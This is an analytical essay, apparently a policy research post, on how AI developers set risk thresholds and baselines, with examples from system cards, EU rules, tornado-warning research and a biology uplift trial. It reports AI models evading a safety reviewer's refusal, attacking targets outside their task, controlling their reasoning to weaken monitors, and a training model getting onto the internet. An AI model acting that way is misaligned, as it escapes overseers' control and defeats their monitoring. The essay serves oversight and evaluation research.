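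Refusal rates say nothing about how much harm a model can do once someone gets past the refusal. Irregular, a security company that tested both models for OpenAI, had them find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. As a crude illustration, multiply the share of jailbreak attempts that get through by the share of challenges solved. That gives 6.2 percent for Sol and 3.2 percent for Astra, so the danger fell by about half, where the refusal rates alone would suggest a fall of four-fifths. If people sent Astra twice as many malicious requests as they sent Sol, the gain would disappear. (This ignores OpenAI's other safeguards, which also count for something.)

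Another test shows a much larger change when the comparison goes back further. OpenAI tells models to write their reasoning in a certain way, such as alternating capital and small letters, and measures how often they succeed. A high success rate is bad because OpenAI's monitors rely on that reasoning. For reasoning of about 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. Astra's rate is almost four times that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 36 times that of GPT-5.5.

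OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that models are aligned, but it did not publish the limit. If the company sets one relative to Astra, it will have accepted the entire rise to date as normal. GPT-6 Sol's score of 23.2 percent is reassuring compared with Astra's but worrying compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### When the test changes

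As with METR's tasks, scores from a changed test can't be compared with earlier ones unless somebody runs the same model on both versions. On September 22, OpenAI replaced five of its alignment tests with slightly updated versions and ran its models again.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, first version | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated version | Astra, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 7.3% | 0% |
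| Attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 59.6% | 0% |

Sol's measured failure rate on the first test rose by almost half, from 5 percent to 7.3 percent, more than twice the 20 percent step in the example above. The cause was probably the new version of the test, although OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. GPT-5.6 Luna's failure rate on the new version was 4.3 percent, compared with Sol's 7.3 percent. Comparing Luna's result with Sol's old 5 percent would make the two models look about equally well behaved.

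OpenAI handled this well, because it kept the old results in the card alongside the new ones, so readers can see how much the test itself affects the scores. Other changes in the card were less careful. OpenAI scored ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, by a revised method that it says slightly raises the results, and it retired several other tests. It also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Each card therefore compares the new model with one or two earlier ones, and readers can't safely combine the cards into a longer series.

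OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent) because recent models score near the maximum. High scores are a good reason to retire a test of progress, which can no longer show improvement, but a safety test is still useful because it would show if a later model got worse. A company could keep a few old safety tests, and it could link old and new tests more easily than METR can because it still has its old models' weights.

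### What "very low" covers

Anthropic uses verbal ratings for the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe through its own actions. It called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance its capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In July, Anthropic also rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low, "but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted in Zvi's post *Claude Opus 5* on the blog thezvi.

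Anthropic still labels the risk "very low", though it says the risk has risen. It attaches no number to the label. If "very low" covered anything under 1 percent, the risk could grow sixteenfold, from 0.05 percent to 0.8 percent, without a new label. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the increase, and "before Mythos Preview" is a proper fixed reference point. But readers also need to know how much the risk has risen, and the executive summary of the Opus 5 card leaves out the comparison.

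Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates the model's alignment risk by comparing it with Fable 5, the strongest model on general release. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk very low. Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, so the card concludes that its risk was very low too. Comparing a new model with the most capable earlier one is stricter than comparing it with its immediate predecessor, and risk could not build up if each new model really were no riskier than that earlier one. But any mistake in the earlier rating would carry over to the new one.

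The comparison also determined how thoroughly Anthropic tested the new model. For biological and chemical weapons, it ran only automated tests on Opus 5 and skipped trials with human participants, because it judged that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5 on those automated tests. For example, Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, and Mythos 5 scored 0.56.

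Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this area, mainly because Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work. In its main example, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second. Zvi didn't accept this as evidence of a weaker model, since a competent user would notice a model idling for eight hours and step in. Three runs are little evidence, and Anthropic relied partly on them when it decided Opus 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons.

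The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar complaint about the previous Opus model, arguing that some reassuring conclusions in its system card depend on comparisons that the card's own findings put in doubt. Its author praises the card as thorough and honest, and does not claim that the model is unsafe.

### When a rival goes first

A company can also compare its model with what rivals already sell. The risk that its model adds to what is already available is the marginal risk, and the total risk includes everything else. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all give marginal risk some role in their policies, as described earlier. OpenAI has the most explicit conditions. If it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area, provided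 that it

- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The argument for such clauses, like the argument against dated baselines, is that withholding what others already offer adds no safety and subjects honest users to needless refusals.

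That argument holds completely only when the rival's safeguards stop no one. Suppose they let 40 of 100 would-be attackers succeed, and a second company sells an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90 percent of those who try it. If the 60 attackers who failed with the first model try the second, and are as likely as anyone else to succeed with it, six of them will, for 46 in all. If the second company relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 60 percent, 24 of the 60 succeed and the total is 64. The second company's stricter safeguards are therefore still worth keeping, even though the rival has raised the danger.

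OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to rule out that relaxation. Its condition about staying ahead of the rival would barely limit it, because stopping 61 percent is more protective than stopping 60. Most of the protection therefore depends on how OpenAI interprets "meaningfully". Small increases in risk can also compound across companies, as they can across releases. If six companies in turn each decide that adding 8 percent to the existing risk is not meaningful, together they raise it by 59 percent.

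The requirement to stay ahead of the rival would stop a race to the bottom if every developer followed it, since none could adopt weaker safeguards than the least careful company. But a developer without such a rule can weaken its safeguards further, and the others may then do the same. OpenAI's clause also does not require it to restore its safeguards if the rival later strengthens its own, so a temporary lapse by one company could permanently lower the standard.

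OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models and their safeguards, as one factor when it assesses whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to that assessment. The group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because the world has become more dangerous, and OpenAI would not have to announce that a rival had influenced the decision.

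A company could reduce these problems by reporting total risk and marginal risk side by side, as Anthropic must now do in its Risk Reports. Readers could then see the total grow even when every addition is small, though the company could still relax its standards.

### The European rule on similar models

The EU's Code of Practice lets companies skip its outside evaluations if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the model must be compared with another already shown to comply with the Code, and that the comparison depends partly on benchmark scores. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies also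 don't have to publish summaries of their safety documents for "similarly safe or safer" models.

The rule makes most sense within one family of models. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and imagines a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it puts similar safeguards on Sonnet, it need not repeat all the work, because Sonnet is weaker and little can go wrong.

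Successive models are a harder case. A model that used the exemption would still comply with the Code, so on this description it could apparently serve as the reference for the next one. Suppose that "similarly safe" tolerates a 5 percent increase in risk, which is well within the error of most tests. Ten models in a row could qualify, each by comparison with the one before, and the last could be 63 percent riskier than the only one that outsiders had examined.

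The Code has a partial safeguard against this. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts any such model on the market and use the criteria in its own framework to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Those criteria include risk tiers, which do not change when a new model comes out. A long chain of models should eventually reach one of these tiers if the company sets them sensibly and applies them honestly. But the company writes the tiers itself and may reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". The exemption removes the outside evaluators, who would be best placed to notice that the tenth model no longer resembles the first.

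The Commission could close the gap by accepting as a reference only a model that outside evaluators have assessed directly. A company could still exempt a smaller version of that model or a minor update to it, but every exempt model would have to be compared directly with one that outside evaluators had assessed.

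## Costs of fixed thresholds: false alarms, anchoring and complacency

An alarm that goes off early enough to be useful will often go off when there is no danger, because the two possible mistakes have such unequal costs. Suppose that a needless alarm costs C and a missed danger costs M. If the probability of danger is *p*, raising the alarm costs (1 − *p*)C on average and staying quiet costs *p*M. Raising it is therefore the cheaper choice when

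*p* > C / (C + M)

If M is 50 times C, the right-hand side is 1/51, or about 2 percent, so an evaluator who sees a 5 percent chance that a new model is dangerous should raise the alarm. Out of 20 such alarms, the 19 false ones will lose 19C in total and the real one will save 50C. The evaluator will look wrong nearly every time, even though the alarms do more good than harm overall.

People disagree about AI alarms partly because they put different numbers into this rule. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon will count a few months of delay as a large loss, which raises C. If M is only four times C, the trigger rises to 20 percent. A company also bears most of C, in lost sales, while the public would bear most of M. If the company counted only a tenth of M, its trigger would be about 17 percent, and its managers could sincerely see a 5 percent alarm as an overreaction.

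The rule also treats each alarm as a separate event. If a false alarm makes people slower to respond to the next one, C should include that damage. Doubling C would raise the 2 percent trigger to nearly 4 percent, so a moderate loss of trust would not change the decision in the 5 percent case, but a severe one might.

### What false alarms do to the next response

In early experiments published in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks and studied how false alarms affected their fear and their attempts to protect themselves. In one design, volunteers had three minutes and three successive warnings in which to act, and most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. If the public behaves the same way, the earliest and least certain warning matters most. But a threatened shock in a laboratory is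 very different from a public emergency.

Tornadoes provide better evidence, since about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, other things being equal.

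They counted casualties, though, and did not observe how people responded to warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed residents soon after a warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, but a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. People may learn to ignore warnings without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects behavior.

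Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Most earlier research on hurricanes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect either. The effect on tornado warnings may well be real, because the casualty figures are hard to dismiss, but it seems much less consistent than the fable suggests.

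American forecasters have nevertheless raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now miss more storms and give residents less time to take cover, though their forecasting skill has not changed. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his paper with Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice affect casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives by trading one for the other.

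An AI company that raised its threshold because earlier alarms were false would make the same trade. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested an alternative. Participants managed a town's winter roads and decided each night whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. (M is $4,000, the penalty minus the cost of the salt, and the rule gives a trigger of 20 percent.) A computer aid advised them, and the experimenters varied how likely a freeze had to be before the aid recommended salt. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), reports that the aid performed as follows over 60 nights with 18 freezes.

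| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Money left if a participant always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $0 |

With the best trigger setting, 64 percent of the recommendations to salt were wrong. Raising the trigger to 30 percent made the advice worse and did not significantly improve participants' trust, compliance or decisions. Telling participants the probability of a freeze helped much more. With the trigger at 20 percent, giving the probability cut the expected cost of their choices from about $1,050 a night to $991. Perfect choices would have cost $920, so this closed almost half of the gap, an effect of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Participants also followed the advice more often when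 they were given the probability.

Stating a probability may work less well for AI, because the probabilities are smaller. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salt was worth buying when the chance of a freeze was about 17 to 23 percent, yet people who saw that number bought it less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. An official who reads "5 percent" might also underreact. LeClerc suggests stating how far a risk exceeds its normal level. For example, a smoker's 1.25 percent risk of lung cancer sounds low until one learns that a non-smoker's is 0.22 percent. He also warns that such comparisons can make people too cautious. An AI warning could include the current risk, the earlier risk and the trigger, such as "5 percent, up from 1 percent for the last model, and we act at 2 percent."

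After a false alarm, an agency can also explain what happened. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), this can reduce skepticism and strengthen trust in later messages.

### When a quiet record counts as evidence

Critics of AI safety often point out that earlier warnings came to nothing. Scott Alexander answers them in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and at 500. The patient now considers the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

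The doctor had said only that each new dose might be harmful, so it is a mistake to count his first three warnings as failed predictions. Alexander sees the same mistake when people point out that worriers wanted scrutiny of AI models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and that nothing terrible happened. Such compute thresholds do become outdated, but a harmless model at one size is little evidence that the next size will be safe.

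The higher the probability a warning gave, the more people should be reassured when the event doesn't happen. Alexander compares two theories about whether Vladimir Putin would respond to new weapons for Ukraine with a nuclear strike. One gives a 2 percent chance after each new weapon, and the other gives zero. Someone who starts out undecided between them should still give the first theory a 48.5 percent chance of being right after three deliveries without a strike, and 45 percent after ten. If the first theory had instead predicted a 50 percent chance each time, ten deliveries without a strike would reduce its probability to about 0.1 percent.

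Alexander limits his argument to dangers that grow with each step, as the risk from a drug grows with the dose. He contrasts these with the case of a pundit who warns before every election that the winner will end democracy. That outcome doesn't become more likely with each election, so she should lose credibility each time it fails to happen, quickly if she claimed near certainty and slowly if she claimed 2 percent.

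He thinks AI is like the drug, since it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists. A critic can agree and still doubt a particular warning. If amateurs fail to make biological weapons because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, improving a chatbot's knowledge of biology may add little danger at any level, and the dose comparison fails for that risk.

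The argument could also protect a forecaster who is wrong, because no single false alarm refutes a low probability. Written records help reveal the error. If someone raises 100 independent alarms at 5 percent each and the estimates are right, the chance that all 100 are false is only 0.6 percent. A forecaster with that record should lower the estimates. But most warnings about AI have not included a probability, so nobody can check them this way.

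### GPT-2 and the biology safeguards

In February 2019, OpenAI gave a warning that was not tied to a number. It announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, saying it was worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode as an example of crying wolf, often claiming that OpenAI had called the model too dangerous to release.

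OpenAI had not predicted a catastrophe, and delaying a research model by nine months did little harm to other people. A small chance of misuse was therefore enough to justify the delay under the alarm rule. The staged release was also a graded response, since OpenAI could watch how people used each version before it published the next. The company would have been easier to defend if it had said how likely it thought serious misuse was and what evidence would lead it to release the rest. Without those statements, nobody can tell whether OpenAI overestimated the risk or took a sensible precaution against misuse that didn't happen.

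The biology safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI added in 2025 are a more important test. Both companies acted because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest randomized trial of that question in a real laboratory. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

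The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 could use the leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone on tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

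Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance could produce.

This result is easy to overstate because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their 95 percent interval runs from the AI group doing about a quarter as well as the internet group to doing 2.6 times as well, so the researchers cannot rule out a doubling.

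Other results favored the AI group slightly. In cell culture, 69 percent of its members succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose an evaluator had given a 10 percent chance that these models double novices' odds of finishing. A trial with 36 percent power would miss such an effect 64 percent of the time, and it would find nothing about 95 percent of the time if the models made no difference. The trial's null result should therefore lower the estimate from 10 percent to about 7, and the AI group's slightly worse performance should lower it further, to roughly 4 or 5. Under the alarm rule, the evaluator should still keep the safeguards if missing the danger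 would be 50 times as bad as keeping needless ones.

What informed people expected also counts against calling the 2025 decisions a false alarm. In a companion study, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish, so a company that asked them would have heard that AI more than doubles the success rate. These forecasts were probably wrong about these models, but the companies had to decide before anyone knew that.

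The trial is weaker evidence about later models. Participants mostly used models of the Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 generation, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. Taking the 2025 result as proof that the 2026 models are safe would repeat the mistake of Alexander's patient.

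But the trial does show what to test next. In the DNA task, the AI models often produced wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials, and better models could correct those mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners learn manual skills by watching, and a more knowledgeable chatbot might not help much with that. Users could also improve, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. A new trial limited to the steps where the models failed could be shorter and might finish before its models were out of date.

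The safeguards have costs too, mostly for honest researchers whose questions the filters block. A company could state in advance which trial result would lead it to loosen them, and loosen the ones that block the most legitimate work first. The 2025 trial could not have met a strict condition of this kind, because its interval was too wide. (The classifiers that block dangerous answers were off during the trial, so it says nothing about how well they work.)

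### Crossings where nothing happens

A company may cross a threshold, add safeguards, release the model and see no harm. Perhaps the threshold was too low, or the safeguards worked, or no capable attacker tried. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which, and the lack of harm makes it easy to assume the threshold was too low. Programmers spent years fixing software that would have misread the year 2000, and when January 1 passed with few failures, many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

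In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure, or a near-miss that avoided failure only by chance. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people with information about near-misses chose riskier options than people without it.

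Dillon and Tinsley found that the risk felt smaller to those people even if they had not lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Stating probabilities may therefore not prevent complacency, since a company's written estimate could stay at 5 percent while its staff became more relaxed. Tying the estimate to an action in advance would help, because the staff would then have to act at 5 percent however safe they felt.

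Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, report that people take more risks after a near-miss if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. NASA's staff took the first view of the foam that struck the space shuttle, and repaired the tiles.

On September 20, 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got onto the internet. An investigator could record this as a successful containment, since OpenAI stopped the run within hours, or treat it as a near-miss and ask what a more determined model could have done between the monitors' alert and the shutdown. OpenAI's long pause afterwards suggests that it saw the incident as a near-miss. Companies could make this approach routine by stating in every incident report what prevented worse harm and whether it would work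 again.

### Risk just below the line

Once a company announces a threshold, its staff and the public tend to ask only whether a model has crossed it, and they anchor on that number as if risk began there. Claude Opus 4.5 fell just short of a preset signal in a biology trial, and Grok 4.1 came within a point of xAI's honesty limit. In both cases, a model that scored slightly above the line would have been almost the same.

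Risks below a threshold still add up. If a company acts only when a model has at least a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, it could release ten models that each have a 1.9 percent chance without ever acting. If those chances are independent, there is about a 17 percent chance that at least one of the models is dangerous.

People may also steer results to the convenient side of a threshold. In a 2016 study of 50,000 statistical tests from leading economics journals, the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues found too few results that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance and too many that narrowly met it. This suggests that researchers had adjusted some analyses until they passed. A company testing its own model wants the result to fall just short of the threshold, and it has the same freedom to choose among reasonable analyses.

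Publishing the distance to the threshold with its margin of error would help, but setting several thresholds with responses of different strength would be better. The alarm rule applies to each added step separately, comparing the extra loss if the step proves needless with the extra harm it prevents if the danger is real. The figures in the table are invented.

| Added step | Extra cost if needless | Extra harm prevented if the danger is real | Take the step above |
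|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Limits on access | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Delayed release | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Halt in development | 900 | 200 | 82% |

With steps like these, a model at 1.9 percent gets more testing and a model at 6 percent gets restricted access, so each threshold matters much less. Because the steps at low probabilities are small, false alarms also do less harm. The table also helps explain the argument over halts. With these figures, a halt makes sense only when the probability of danger reaches 82 percent, but if every harm were ten times as large, that trigger would fall to 31 percent. People who want to stop early and people who want to wait may therefore agree about the evidence but disagree about how large the catastrophe would be.

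A ladder of responses invites the salami tactics that Schelling described, because a company can always argue that the present case belongs one rung lower. Graded responses are therefore better suited to a company's safeguards than to uses that people want to prohibit outright, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

### After a limit is missed

A fixed threshold can also do harm if people give up once it is crossed. The closest parallel is the argument over climate deadlines. In 2018 the UN's climate panel reported that holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners and journalists turned this into "12 years" to save the planet. In 2019 Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues published the commentary *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*. They and other critics worried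 that if the date passed without visible collapse, people might decide that the scientists had exaggerated, and those who still believed the scientists might conclude that it was too late to act.

Supporters of the deadline could point to the school strikes and the national targets for net-zero emissions that followed, though nobody can say how many of these the deadline caused. Evidence that missed limits lead to fatalism is also thin. In 2024 the world had its first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than before industrialization, and governments did not abandon their climate policies as a result. (The limit concerns the average over many years, so one hot year does not breach it.)

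Climate scientists have a good answer to fatalism. Every additional tenth of a degree does more damage, so limiting warming to 1.6°C is still worth fighting for after it passes 1.5°C. The same reasoning applies to the misuse of AI, since two dangerous models without safeguards are worse than one. It works less well for people who fear a point after which humans could no longer regain control. But nobody knows where that point is, and a line chosen by scientists or diplomats is very unlikely to coincide with it.

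People may soon think that some limits set for AI have been missed. The Global Call set the end of 2026 as the deadline for an agreement on red lines, and AI has arguably crossed the line on autonomous cyberattacks that scientists drew in Beijing. A red line would be less likely to lose its meaning if it came with a required response to a breach. The Beijing statement could have added that if an AI system carries out such an attack, its developer should stop using it until outside investigators have reported. Governments would then have had a specific demand to make of OpenAI in July 2026, even if they had failed to prevent the attack.
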